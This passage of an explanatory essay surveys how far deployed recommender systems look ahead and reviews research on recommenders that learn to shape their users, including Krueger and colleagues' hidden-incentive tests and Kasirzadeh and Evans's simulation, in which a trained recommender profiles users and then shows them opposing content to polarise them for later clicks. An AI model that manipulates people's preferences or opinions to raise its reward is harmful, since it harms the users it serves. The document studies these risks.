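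They were right about who would lead. In September, Willison (2026) quoted the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis on OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra, which scored 61 on the firm's Intelligence Index, five points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and also behind Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. Companies built all three as general-purpose models, and none grew out of a recommender system.

But Meta also owns Facebook and Instagram. When Meta (2026) announced its third-quarter results, Mark Zuckerberg spoke of "personal superintelligence for everyone" and of Muse Wonder, which he called the company's first frontier model. Google had its own ambitions when the thread was written. Jeff Dean, who led its AI research, announced in 2021 that the company was developing a general-purpose system. Some companies now both pursue general intelligence and run platforms that optimise for engagement, which the sceptics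 treated as the work of separate organisations. These companies can use their general models in their feeds. This makes a generally capable recommender more likely and Hoang's route to AGI less likely.

The prediction that platforms would stop adding resources looks weaker. *Meta says its expanded processing capacity is driving ad results* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Meta credits added computing power for more effective ads. Meta was explaining its spending to investors, however, and the claim concerns ads rather than the videos and posts between them. Meta's capital spending had nearly doubled in a year, according to *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026), though much of that presumably went on Muse and other AI projects. Meta's revenue rose by 26% while its costs, which included billions in legal settlements, rose by 68%. A lack of ideas for using computers doesn't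 seem to be what limits Meta's spending.

The sceptic also said that if the builders were at all worried about planning, they would make the reward myopic. The sceptic then admitted that perhaps they should already be doing so, and weren't because of the money. That concession matters because a company can find a longer horizon worth paying for even if it has no interest in general intelligence.

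### An engineer's account

An engineer who had built music recommenders at a large technology company objected that these systems aren't black boxes to the people who build them. The main music model fed many carefully crafted input signals through a few layers of a small neural network, and data scientists devised the formula that combined its predictions. The company tested every tweak on a huge number of users. A 0.5% rise in a secondary measure that data scientists had shown to correlate with the company's main goal was a major win.

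The goal was account retention. The engineer's team had found that, beyond a certain point, more listening did little to improve it. They also sorted content into groups, avoided encouraging engagement with some, and promoted others that seemed to correlate with how happy people said they were with the service in the long term. The engineer explicitly didn't claim that every social media company behaved this way.

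The host of Sound Expertise (2021) similarly said that people at technology companies endlessly tweak the algorithms and bring their own ideas and values to the job. The host was introducing an interview with Nick Seaver, who studies music recommendation.

The system that the engineer described seems unlikely to have contained a long-range planner. A small network that predicts clicks, skips and saves has little room for one, and its builders were watching closely. But the engineer had left the company a couple of years before describing it, and was already seeing transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, take over the parts that dealt with text. X still combines its predictions with a formula whose weights people set by hand, so this part of the account holds. A transformer now makes those predictions, though, and engineers can't inspect how it reaches them as easily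 as they can read a weight in a configuration file.

Even with the older design, the engineer found it hard to predict the social side effects of maximising engagement, since someone can understand how a model works without knowing what it does to people. Optimising for retention, a longer-term goal than clicks, probably protects users from some crude tricks. But a company that keeps whichever version retains the most accounts may keep one that does so by changing what people want, even if nobody notices how it works. A hundred tweaks that each add 0.5% compound to a gain of about 65%.

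### Runaway interest without a planner

Even if the sceptics are right and no recommender looks further ahead than the next click, one could still push people's interests to extremes. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019), by Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, shows this with a simple model.

In the model, each item has a number m for how much the user currently likes it, positive for interest and negative for dislike. An item can be a single video or a whole category. The user clicks with probability 1/(1 + e^(−m)), which is 50% when m is 0, 62% when it is 0.5 and 88% when it is 2. m rises by a small amount d each time the user clicks the item and falls by d each time the user sees it without clicking.

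With d at 0.01, an item that starts at 0.5 gains about 0.0024 per showing on average. Once it reaches 2, it gains about 0.0076, because the user now clicks more often. An item that starts at −0.5 loses 0.0024 on average and keeps falling. Small initial differences therefore grow even if the recommender does nothing except keep showing the item.

Jiang and colleagues call interest "degenerate" if it moves arbitrarily far from where it started, and prove two results about an item that the system shows again and again for ever:

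- **Weak degeneracy.** Interest eventually goes beyond any limit, though it may come back. This requires only some level above which interest always has a chance of rising and below which it always has a chance of falling. A long enough run of steps in one direction will then carry it past any limit, and with unlimited showings such a run is certain to happen.
- **Strong degeneracy.** Interest goes to an extreme and stays there. Each single step must also have a maximum size, and when interest is already very high or very low, its average step must be away from the middle by at least some fixed amount. Every time interest gets far enough out, it then has a better than even chance of never returning.

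The condition for weak degeneracy is so mild that a fair coin satisfies it. If each toss raised or lowered a user's interest by the same amount, that interest would eventually wander past any limit, but this would not be an echo chamber. The condition that matters is that showings push interest outwards on average, which is a claim about people. In a simpler version of the model, if each showing multiplies interest by 1.01, interest doubles after 70 showings and keeps growing. If each showing multiplies it by 0.99 because the user is getting bored, it halves in about the same time and fades away. Experiments on people are needed to find out which case describes real viewers.

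The simulations illustrate the same point, perhaps by accident. The researchers drew d at random between −0.01 and 0.01, so for about half the items a click lowers interest. They state that interest in every item must run to an extreme. But interest in an item with a negative d moves back towards zero whenever it drifts away, so the item fails their condition for strong degeneracy.

They tested five recommenders on simulated users, each showing five of 100 items at every step for 5,000 steps. One chose items at random, and two were standard bandit algorithms. The Oracle knew the user's current interests exactly and always showed the five items that interested the user most. The Optimal Oracle ignored current interest and showed the five items with the largest d, those in which the user's interest would change fastest.

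Under every recommender except the random one, both what the system showed and what the user liked most soon narrowed to five items. The Optimal Oracle moved interests fastest by far, followed by the Oracle, the two bandits and the random recommender. The Oracle only gives people what they most want at that moment and doesn't represent what will happen next, yet it produces runaway interest faster than less accurate systems do. Better prediction therefore doesn't protect the user, and can make things worse.

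Random choices did not always help. Adding a little noise to the Oracle sped up the process, because it sometimes turned up an item in which interest grew faster than in the current favourites. Larger amounts of noise slowed it down. The best remedy was to keep adding new items while continuing to explore. This stopped the runaway for both bandits if the supply grew steadily enough, but it failed for both Oracles.

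YouTube's supply of videos is growing, but if the items that matter are categories, such as partisan politics, thousands of new videos in one category count as a single item. The supply of categories grows slowly if at all. The model also has only one user, whose interest in one item doesn't affect interest in another, and the recommender can't observe real interests directly. *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (2024), on the role of mathematical models in the subject, cites later studies of such loops by Kalimeris and colleagues (2021), on how recommenders amplify preferences, and by Khosravi and colleagues (2023), on bandit problems whose state changes over time.

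### Telling a loop from steering

The Oracle also produces viewers with narrow or extreme tastes, so evidence of steering has to come from the choices the recommender made along the way.

Suppose a viewer's interest in cookery is 1 and moves by 0.001 per showing, while interest in conspiracy theories is 0.2 and moves by 0.01. The viewer would click on cookery 73% of the time and on conspiracy theories 55% of the time, so the Oracle shows cookery. Showing conspiracy theories every time instead would lose clicks at first. Typically, their click rate would overtake cookery's after about 370 showings, and total clicks would catch up after roughly 700. A recommender that has both click rates and still keeps showing conspiracy theories is acting as if those later clicks count.

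Exploration could look like planning for a while, because a bandit also shows items with lower estimated click rates. It should stop once those estimates are good, so continuing to show such items is stronger evidence of planning. Even then, the reason may be harmless, as when a system recommends the first episode of a good series.

These cases would be easier to tell apart by comparing two groups of viewers who have the same tastes now, but whose tastes change easily in one group and hardly at all in the other. A recommender that only follows current interest would treat both groups alike at the start, while one that steers interest has an incentive to show conspiracy theories only to the first group. The Optimal Oracle is a crude example of a recommender that steers, since it ranks items purely by how easily they move the user. It is not a good planner, because it also shows items the user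 dislikes and lowers their interest in them further.

A company could make these comparisons with its own logs, which contain the predicted click rate for every item the system considered. An outside researcher can usually see only the items that were shown. The company could also retrain the system to optimise only for the immediate click. Steering that depended on later rewards should then disappear, but the Oracle's loop would continue unchanged.

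## How far ahead deployed recommenders are trained to look

Steering a viewer pays only if the viewer's later behaviour still counts for something when the benefit arrives. With the cookery fan and the conspiracy videos, this took roughly 700 showings. Platforms' own papers describe three ways in which later behaviour can count:

- A recommender can use reinforcement learning to estimate how much engagement will follow each choice, and favour the choices with the highest estimates.
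- It can predict one delayed outcome, such as whether someone will return to an item within seven days, and add this prediction to the ranking formula.
- Engineers can run A/B tests and keep the version that brings more people back, even if every version learns only from clicks.

The training horizons in these papers run from about half an hour to a few weeks. A/B tests can cover months, but they provide much less precise feedback.

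### SlateQ, YouTube's experiment of 2019

Ie and colleagues called practical recommenders largely myopic when they introduced an alternative, SlateQ, which they tested on YouTube's home page. A slate is the set of items that a person sees together. There are more than a billion billion ways to choose a slate of ten videos from 300 candidates, so no system could learn the value of each slate from experience.

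SlateQ instead learns a value for each video and works out the slate's value from those. This requires two assumptions: that a person picks at most one video before getting a new slate, and that only the picked video affects what the person does next. It follows that

value of a slate = sum over its videos of (chance that the person picks the video) × (long-term value of the video if picked)

The long-term value is the engagement with the video itself plus the discounted value of everything that follows.

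Suppose the home page can show a news clip and a lecture, which the viewer would pick 30% and 10% of the time. The clip brings 5 minutes of watching now and 10 in total, and the lecture brings 8 now and 40 in total. A myopic system counts only the minutes watched now, so it puts the clip first (0.3 × 5 = 1.5 minutes, against 0.1 × 8 = 0.8 for the lecture). SlateQ counts the total, so it puts the lecture first (0.1 × 40 = 4 minutes, against 0.3 × 10 = 3 for the clip). The slate of both is worth 7 minutes, ignoring anything the viewer does later after picking neither.

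The system learns the estimates from pairs of consecutive visits. When someone watches a video and later returns to the home page, the system calculates the value of the new slate with the formula above, discounts it, and adds the engagement with the first video. The sum becomes the training target for the first video, so engagement on later visits counts towards the estimates for videos watched earlier.

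A frightening thumbnail might affect someone who never clicks on it, but SlateQ assumes that unpicked videos have no effect, so it would attribute the change to whatever the person did click. Ie and colleagues accept that unpicked items may make users curious later, but consider the assumption a reasonable simplification.

Visits to YouTube can be minutes or weeks apart, so the experiment discounted future rewards by elapsed time rather than by the number of visits. A reward at time t₂ counted g^((t₂ − t₁)/c) as much as one at time t₁, where g is the discount factor and c sets the time scale. The system also ignored rewards more than N days away. The paper gives no values for c and N, so readers can't tell how far ahead the system looked. If g were 0.9, a reward a week later would keep 48% of its weight with c set to a day, but only about one fifty-millionth with c set to an hour.

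The live test lasted three weeks and covered a small share of users. The control was YouTube's highly optimised production model. The new model had the same inputs and almost the same network, but estimated long-term instead of immediate engagement. Users who got the new model's recommendations spent more time per session, and the increase was consistent and statistically significant. Ie and colleagues show the size of the increase only in a graph.

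This is good evidence that looking ahead can improve a recommender's results, because the two systems differed in little else. We can't tell from it whether the new model matched people's tastes better or changed those tastes.

### Earlier systems at YouTube, Facebook and Kuaishou

YouTube was already using reinforcement learning in 2018. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a production model that added up rewards over 4 to 10 hours. The REINFORCE method makes a past recommendation more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. The production model was one of many that proposed candidate videos, and a separate ranking model determined which ones viewers saw.

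The paper's best-known result, a 0.85% rise in watch time, doesn't measure the benefit of a longer horizon, because both groups in the test had the same reward over the same hours. The gain came from a correction for the fact that YouTube shows several videos at once. Random exploration raised watch time by 0.07%, and a correction for biased data had no detectable effect on it. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out, each improved version became the control for the next test, so these effects don't add up to a total.

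Facebook used reinforcement learning to decide whether to send people notifications. The system described in Gauci, Conti and colleagues' *Horizon* (2018) estimates the long-term value of sending a notification and of dropping it, and sends it if the difference is large enough. It receives a reward when the person is active on Facebook and a small penalty for each notification. The reward can come hours or even days later. For people who manage Facebook pages, the training data covered several weeks, so that the system could find those who would stay active if it kept notifying them. The new policy improved daily, weekly and monthly measures for this group, but the paper doesn't report by how much.

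Horizon also includes a model that predicts how a user's recorded state will change after each action. Engineers use it to check whether reinforcement learning is worth using. If actions don't affect anything that predicts later reward, a bandit is enough. Facebook's engineers could therefore check whether a system could gain by changing the user's state, although that state may be something as harmless as the number of unread notifications. The model helps engineers set up the problem and doesn't choose notifications.

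The longest well-documented training horizon is at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app. Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, trained a system to shorten the time before people reopen the app. At each request, the system sets eight weights on predicted responses such as watch time, likes and comments, and the app shows the six videos with the highest weighted scores. The system might learn that some people come back sooner if likes count for more, but it can affect which videos they see only by changing these eight weights.

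The system's discount factor is 0.95 per session, with no discounting within a session, so its horizon is roughly 20 sessions. That is five days for someone who opens the app four times a day and almost three weeks for someone who opens it once a day. In the live test, the control group's weights came from a standard search method. After 100 days, people using the new system opened the app 0.45% more often than the control group, and 0.2% more people used it each day.

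A simulation in the same paper isolates the effect of the horizon. With a simplified version that counted only the next return, simulated users returned after 2.00 days on average. With a discount factor of 0.9, which also counts later returns, the average was 1.96 days, so the longer horizon brought users back about 2% sooner.

Retention is difficult to use as a reward because nobody can tell which of several hundred videos brought a person back. *PrefRec* (Xue, Sun and colleagues, 2022) proposes learning the reward from comparisons. A teacher, either a person or a simple program, compares two user histories and picks the one in which the user becomes more active. A model then learns to assign a reward to each recommendation so that the preferred histories get higher totals. The teacher ignores why the user became more active, so it would not distinguish a delighted user from one who can't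 stop scrolling.

How far ahead a recommender looks can determine whether steering a user increases total clicks. Suppose the cookery fan sees ten recommendations an hour. A ten-hour window then covers 100 recommendations, too few for the conspiracy videos to make up the clicks they lose at first. If the same person watches 50 clips a session and later clicks are discounted at Kuaishou's rate, the conspiracy videos produce a net gain after about 18 sessions. Kuaishou's system couldn't target conspiracy theories this precisely with its eight dials, but a system that chose the videos itself could.

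### Newer systems that look ahead within a session

Reinforcement learning doesn't always give a recommender a long horizon. According to *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026), OneRec, a newer Kuaishou system, uses reinforcement learning to make recommendations agree with the platform's ranking model, not to optimise long-term reward. OneRec therefore looks only as far ahead as that ranking model does.

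Engineers at Pinterest have extended the horizon to a whole session. *RecoMind* (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, 2025) turned an existing model of users' immediate responses into a simulated user, and trained a recommender on it by trial and error. In a live test on an unnamed video streaming platform, the number of videos watched for longer than ten seconds rose by 15.81%, and session depth rose by 4.71% among sessions with at least ten interactions.

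These gains are very large by the standards of the field, even though the system isn't rewarded for anything that happens after a session. Each training session ends when the simulated user leaves. During the session, the list of recent videos and responses changes, but the description of the user's lasting interests stays fixed. The recommender therefore can't learn to give someone a lasting taste for cooking, though it can learn that a third cooking video in a row bores people.

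Matveev and colleagues, most of whom work at the Russian technology company VK, built a music recommender that plans by simulating the user's future responses and choosing the track with the highest predicted total reward. The reward is 1 for a like and 0.1 for hearing a whole track. Future rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.9 per track, which gives a rough horizon of ten tracks, or half an hour if a track lasts three minutes.

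More simulation led to higher predicted rewards, but those predictions came from a model of users, which may have errors that a planner learns to exploit. The researchers tested the system only on recorded data. Still, the system does plan in the strict sense, an ability the researchers built in rather than one that emerged unexpectedly from engagement training.

### Predicting a delayed outcome

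Pinterest's ranking model can favour return visits without reinforcement learning. People on Pinterest save images, called Pins, to their own collections. In *Save, Revisit, Retain*, Jiang, Ordorica and colleagues (2025) matched the log of saved Pins with the log of what people later did in their collections. A recommendation counts as a success if the person saved the Pin and either clicked on it again within the following six days or scrolled past it again on the same day. The ranking model learns to predict this outcome when it recommends a Pin, and the ranking formula gives the prediction 1.27 times the weight of an ordinary save.

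Pinterest looked no more than a week ahead because revisits to saved Pins drop off quickly. People click again on 4.7% of saved Pins on the first day, but on only 0.5% on day five and 0.3% on day nine.

Pinterest tested the model from 29 April to 26 June 2025, with about 12 million users in each group. Same-day clicks on saved Pins rose by 0.95% per user and seven-day clicks by 1.18%. The number of people making these clicks rose by 1.17% for same-day clicks and 1.42% for seven-day clicks. Total time on Pinterest rose by 0.39% and active users by 0.1%. Saves rose most in topics with high predicted revisit rates, such as beauty and architecture, and fell in topics with low ones, such as finance and health.

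A system like this can reward influence without ever planning a sequence. Suppose people are equally likely to save two Pins, but 20% of them return to the first and only 5% to the second. The model learns the difference, and the platform ranks the first Pin higher. That Pin could be a weekend recipe or a skincare post that leaves people worried about their skin and keeps them checking, and the training label would be the same. Training rewards only accuracy, but the platform promotes Pins with high predictions, so it promotes whatever brings people back.

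The system will rank some Pins higher because of return visits they didn't cause. Jiang and colleagues warn that people who revisit quickly may already be more active, so a Pin that appeals to heavy users can look as if it causes return visits. The A/B test shows that the new system as a whole had an effect, but not which Pins produced it.

Sequences can still matter indirectly, because whether someone returns within a week depends partly on what else Pinterest shows them that week. If Pin A works well because Pin B usually follows it, A's label includes that benefit. When the next version of the model changes what usually follows, the labels change too. SlateQ's live version worked in much the same way. It estimated what would follow under the existing recommender, ranked by that estimate, and repeated the process with new data. The main difference is that Pinterest's label covers only seven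 days, whereas SlateQ's estimates pass value back through a chain of visits.

Pinterest has since added labels with shorter delays, described in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026). Each recommendation gets credit for the saves, downloads and screenshots that follow it in the same session, with more credit for those that come sooner. In tests of three to four weeks, rewarding later downloads and screenshots raised the number of sessions with a meaningful action by 0.36%. Weekly active users rose by about 0.1%.

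To choose these labels, the researchers looked at people who had been active on no more than one day a week for two weeks. About 4% of them switched to at least three days a week for the next two weeks. Saving Pins and exploring related ones in depth tended to precede the switch. Light browsing across many categories was associated with a lower chance of switching, after adjusting for how much each person had seen. The resulting label covers only a session, but the researchers chose it because it was linked to activity over the following two weeks, so a recommender with a short horizon can indirectly optimise for a longer one.

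One of the new labels rewards something close to a change in the user. It doubles the training weight of a Pin that someone engages with if the Pin is unlike all of that person's known interests. The share of weekly users with two or more kinds of interest in Pinterest rose by 0.18%, though this may reflect discovery rather than a shift in preferences. Either way, Pinterest's engineers built the link between broader interests and return visits into the training, so the algorithm didn't have to learn it by itself.

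### A/B tests as an outer loop

A platform can select for return visits even if its recommender never trains on them, because engineers can choose to keep systems that raise retention. *AIGQ* (2026) describes a system that suggests search queries on the shopping site Taobao. Its reinforcement learning uses rewards based on clicks, but the system also raised seven-day retention by 3.73% in a thirty-day A/B test.

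This is an outer loop, a slower process that selects among learning systems by their results over a longer period. In the next section's simulations, such a loop can reveal an incentive that ordinary training leaves hidden.

At Pinterest, Wang and colleagues added a penalty for disappointing Pins, which at first lowered the ranking of Pins that people tended to open for less than a second and then abandon. The overall figures for the home feed improved, but longer measurement showed that less active users were engaging less and returning less often. The engineers cut the threshold to half a second for those users and relaunched the penalty, and this time the trends in daily and weekly use stayed positive for both more and less active users. Retention wasn't part of the penalty's label, but it still shaped the system because the engineers kept measuring it and replaced the version that did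 badly.

An A/B test provides very little information, though. Pinterest trained its revisit model on about 6.6 billion examples, while a company that runs a thousand tests a year learns only which version did better in each of roughly a thousand comparisons. That is enough to tune thresholds and shift the balance between kinds of content, but hardly enough to work out a strategy for each viewer. The more serious possibility is that training happens to produce such a strategy, and the company keeps it because tests show that it raises retention.

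The loop's time horizon depends on how long engineers run each test. YouTube's tests run from a week to several months, according to Goodrow. At Kuaishou, the gain in app openings grew slowly for 80 days and then rose sharply until day 100, so a two-week test would have missed much of it. Simionato, Tonon and colleagues (2026) say in *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value* that companies typically judge tests on results from a limited period.

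The Huawei researchers want to extend that period by calculation. Their example is a streaming service that adds advertisements between streams. People click on the new ads at first, then learn to ignore them, and some leave in annoyance. In simulations based on two weeks of data from 41,768 users, the ordinary analysis showed a gain of 0.32 in the number of clicks, while the estimated long-term effect on those who stayed was close to zero. Including the clicks lost from people who left brought the total effect over users' remaining time on the service to −0.70.

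A company that adopted this method would be selecting for a user's whole future value after tests of only 7 to 14 days. But the method estimates that value by fitting curves to data from those days and extending them. If recommendations took six months to change someone's politics, with no measurable effect in the first two weeks, the extended curves would not reflect the change.

### The horizons in hours and days

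Some of these conversions depend on assumptions about how often people use a service, so they are only approximate.

| System | What training counts | Approximate time ahead |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube candidate generator (Chen and colleagues) | Rewards over a fixed window | 4–10 hours |
| YouTube's SlateQ test (Ie and colleagues) | Later visits, discounted by time | At most N days; N undisclosed |
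| Facebook notifications (Gauci and colleagues) | Later activity, discounted | Hours to days; perhaps weeks for page managers |
| Kuaishou retention (Cai and colleagues) | About 20 sessions | 5 days at four sessions a day, 20 days at one |
| RecoMind (Ben Ayed and colleagues) | The rest of the session | Minutes to an hour or so |
| Pinterest revisits (Jiang and colleagues) | Return to a saved Pin | Up to 7 days |
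| Pinterest downstream rewards (Wang and colleagues) | Later actions in the session | Minutes to hours |
| VK music research (Matveev and colleagues) | About 10 tracks | Half an hour |

Russell's claim that recommenders pursued a long-term objective in 2019 was therefore partly right. YouTube and Facebook had systems that counted later behaviour, but YouTube's production system counted it only over a period of hours, which leaves very little time for a change in someone's politics to increase the reward. A gradual change could still increase the reward if each step did so within those hours, but the recommender would have no incentive to accept a lower reward today for a more predictable viewer next year.

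These papers often leave out the most useful details. The SlateQ paper doesn't give its time scale, so readers can't tell whether YouTube was testing a horizon of hours or of weeks. Facebook's discount factor is also missing, and without it they can't tell how much, if at all, a notification's effect next month mattered. None of the papers gives the full rule managers use to decide whether to launch a new version, so outsiders can't tell how much short-term engagement a company would give up for better retention. Nor do the papers describe the complete system behind today's main feed on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram or TikTok. A published horizon applies to one component on one date, and another component, or the next A/B test, may have a longer one.

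## Simulated recommenders that learned to influence their users

In a simulation, researchers program the users, so unlike in a live test, they know what each user likes and how each recommendation changes those preferences. They can then see whether a learning system learns to use this influence. The first experiments of this kind appeared between 2020 and 2022. They are tiny by today's standards, and one has only five users and three kinds of article.

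### Incentives that a learner misses

A recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks can gain, as in Russell's argument, by making its users easier to predict. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) named this kind of change auto-induced distributional shift, meaning a change in a learning system's future inputs caused by its own outputs. It isn't always bad. A good collision alarm makes drivers brake, which prevents many of the crashes it predicts and so changes its own data.

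An incentive for some behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would improve the system's performance. It is *revealed* to a learner that, given enough capacity and training, would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, and *hidden* from a learner that would not. The learner *pursues* the incentive if it behaves that way. For example, if some types of reader are harder to predict than others, a news recommender has an incentive to drive those readers away. A myopic recommender gets no credit for their departure, so the incentive stays hidden. A different training method might reveal it, but the recommender might still not pursue it, perhaps because working out which articles make people leave is too hard.

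Krueger and colleagues wrote two very small problems, which they call unit tests, to find out which training methods reveal such incentives. In both, a learner can get better results later by accepting worse results now, and it passes if it ignores this opportunity.

The first is a prediction problem. At every step the learner predicts two random numbers that average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. But if its guess for the second number is above 0.5, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step. The second number has a variance of 1, so guessing just above 0.5 raises the expected squared error from 1 to about 1.25. If the first number also normally has a variance of 1, this guess adds about 0.25 to the learner's expected error now and removes 1 at the next step.

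The other is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous move:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round, but cooperating adds a whole point to the next. Cooperation is therefore worthwhile at any discount factor above 0.5. The learners in the test had a discount factor of 0, so they should have defected. Cooperating counts as a failure because it is equivalent to giving up a click today to make the user more likely to click tomorrow.

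### Why selection can make short-sighted learners invest

Ordinary learners almost never failed either test. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, an outer loop around many learners training side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth and makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate. Although the reward and discount factor stayed the same and each learner still adjusted itself only to the current reward, learners in large populations now often sacrificed present reward for future reward.

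In the game, each learner's policy is a single probability of cooperating, q, which changes slowly. Within a round, every learner gains by defecting, so ordinary training pushes q down. But a learner's average reward per round is q/2 − 1/2, so the learners that cooperate most tend to score best. The outer loop compares whole learners and copies the best scorers, which favours a high q. Larger populations failed more often because they were more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner. Short intervals between selections also increased failures because they gave the outer loop more chances to select.

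Learners failed even when the interval was a single round, so that the outer loop used only one reward. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the last round, and its current reward includes the benefit. Suppose five learners all cooperate and earn 0, and then one defects. It earns 1/2, and the outer loop copies it over another learner. The copy also earns 1/2 at first, but the original's earlier defection now reduces its reward to −1/2, which is less than the cooperators earn. Defection therefore can't take over the population.

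To separate these explanations, Krueger and colleagues tried an outer loop that maximises the total reward over each interval. It produced cooperation only when the interval was longer than one round, as expected if the cooperation came from optimising reward over multiple rounds.

A simple value-learner with no outer loop and a discount factor of 0 still cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. It keeps a running average of the reward that has followed each move, usually makes the move with the higher average, and acts at random a tenth of the time. Because it mostly repeats its last move, most of its cooperation follows cooperation and earns 0, while a spell of defection earns 1/2 in the first round and −1/2 in every round after that. The two averages can end up almost level, at about −0.07, and the learner keeps returning to cooperation. If each move were equally likely to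 follow cooperation or defection, the averages would be 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating, and the learner would defect.

An engineer who finds a discount factor of 0 in the code therefore can't be completely sure that the system will behave myopically. But this failure occurred in ten of 30 runs, and only because the researchers started the learner in the cooperative state with one invented memory of a bad round of defection. Without that setup, it always learned to defect.

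The failures under population-based training are more relevant to real platforms, since A/B tests are also an outer loop, though a much weaker one.

### Simulated news readers

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step a reader arrives, and the recommender predicts which article the reader will click and puts one at the top. Readers of that type then become more interested in the top article's subject and less interested in others. They also become more likely to visit again, by an amount that depends on how much the top article interested them.

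The recommender was a small neural network that learned by ordinary supervised prediction. The researchers ran 20 trials with population-based training, in which the most accurate learners replaced the least accurate every ten steps, and 20 trials without it. Each trial had 20 learners. With population-based training, the learners became accurate sooner, the readership and the readers' interests changed faster, and those interests changed more in total. After a few hundred steps, the readership had usually shrunk to a single type of reader.

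Readers drifted even without selection, because the researchers had built the drift into them. A recommender that predicts better might also speed up the drift without exploiting anything, as the Oracle did in the simulations by Jiang and colleagues at DeepMind. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared learners with the same accuracy. Selection was associated with more change in the readers when accuracy was above 60%, but with less change when accuracy was low.

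They conclude that only fairly strong learners can pick up the incentive. Drift could also cause high accuracy as well as result from it, because a readership that has shrunk to one type is easier to predict. The finding held only when the reader types started out about equally common and the readership changed faster than individual interests.

### Context swapping

If selection rewards learners for giving up points now to get more from their users later, one remedy is to make sure another learner gets the later points. Krueger and colleagues do this with a method they call context swapping, which runs several copies of the environment and moves every learner to a different copy at each step. A learner that cooperates then gives the extra point to whichever learner arrives next, so the cooperator scores worse by comparison.

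In the unit tests, this reduced cooperation almost to the level of ordinary learners. The main exception was a population of ten with selection after every round, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It also stopped the value-learner from cooperating in most rounds.

In the news simulation, context swapping made no noticeable difference to the drift under population-based training, and without that training it mainly slowed learning. The researchers think the method doesn't suit this problem because the copies come to have different kinds of users. One copy may soon have mostly sports fans and another mostly readers of political news, so a learner that has adapted to the first does badly when moved to the second. A platform that swapped recommenders between groups of users would have the same difficulty if the groups became less alike, and it would also need groups that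 don't influence one another.

### A diagram of the user's hidden opinions

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, first released in 2021, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) pointed out that platforms don't do reinforcement learning through population-based training of small predictors. They studied a recommender that is rewarded for later clicks by design. They began with a causal influence diagram, which shows what affects what in a decision problem. Squares stand for decisions, circles for uncertain facts and diamonds for rewards. A solid arrow means that one thing affects another, and a dashed arrow into a decision marks information the system has when it decides.

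The simplest diagram of a recommender contains a record of the user's past behaviour, a recommendation, the updated record and a reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans use an example to show that it also needs a node for the opinions and interests that the record doesn't capture. Alice and Bob are students who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics, so the system has identical records for them. Alice clicked because she cares about politics, and Bob because his friends were in the photos. If the next article is about federal politics, Alice is more likely to click, and the records can't explain this difference.

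What people read may also change those opinions, so the diagram needs an arrow from each recommendation to the user's later opinions. This creates the path

recommendation → hidden opinions → later clicks → later reward

User tampering means influencing a user's preferences or opinions as a means to later engagement. It is *learnable* if the diagram contains a path from recommendations, through the user's preferences or opinions, to later engagement. A trained policy *exploits* it if the policy chooses recommendations for their effect on the user's opinions. Tampering changes the user but leaves the reward function intact, since a click still counts as one click.

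An arrow in the diagram shows that an effect is possible, not how large it is or whether any algorithm would find it. So in the terms of Krueger and colleagues, learnable tampering is at most an incentive that is present, while exploited tampering is an incentive that the learner pursues. The diagram can't show whether a given training method would reveal the incentive, so Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a recommender to find out.

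One of their examples doesn't involve politics. A drinks company's advertisement shows someone drinking its product after a basketball game. A recommender might learn to show people posts about basketball first, because those who become interested in the sport respond better to the advertisement.

### Profile, polarise, satisfy

The simulated recommender makes 30 recommendations to one user, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing item. It gets a point for each click, with a discount factor of 0.999, so later clicks count almost in full. The five users differ in how likely they are to click on each kind of item. The "strong left" user clicks on left-wing items with probability 0.4 and on the other two kinds with probability 0.1. The "strong right" user does the same with right-wing items. The other three users are two moderates and a centrist.

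Showing left-wing users a right-wing item multiplies their chance of clicking on left-wing items by a random factor between 1.01 and 1.10, up to a maximum chance of 0.75. Left-wing items raise right-wing users' chance of clicking on right-wing items in the same way. Kasirzadeh and Evans took the idea from research on real people, in which exposure to opposing views on social media sometimes increased polarisation, but they chose the numbers themselves.

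The recommender learned through Q-learning, a value-learning method like SlateQ's. For roughly the first quarter of the 30 recommendations, the trained policy showed left-wing users centrist and left-wing items, and their reactions revealed their political leaning. In the second quarter it showed them mostly right-wing items, although they rarely clicked on them. In the second half it showed them mostly left-wing items, which they had by then become more likely to click. With right-wing users it did the reverse. Centrist users favoured neither wing, and the policy showed them a mix of items that matched their original tastes.

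Retraining repeatedly produced much the same policy. The policy also worked on four users who had not appeared in training, such as an "extremely left" user with a 0.5 chance of clicking on left-wing items. This isn't very surprising, because the recommender receives only counts of what it has shown and what the user has clicked, and new users of a similar kind produce similar counts.

### When the investment pays

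A simplified example shows why the middle phase can be worthwhile. Suppose the recommender has already identified the strong-left user. Showing 30 left-wing items yields 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks on average. If showing ten right-wing items first raises the chance of a left-wing click to 0.75, those ten items yield an average of one click and the remaining 20 left-wing items yield 15, for a total of 16.

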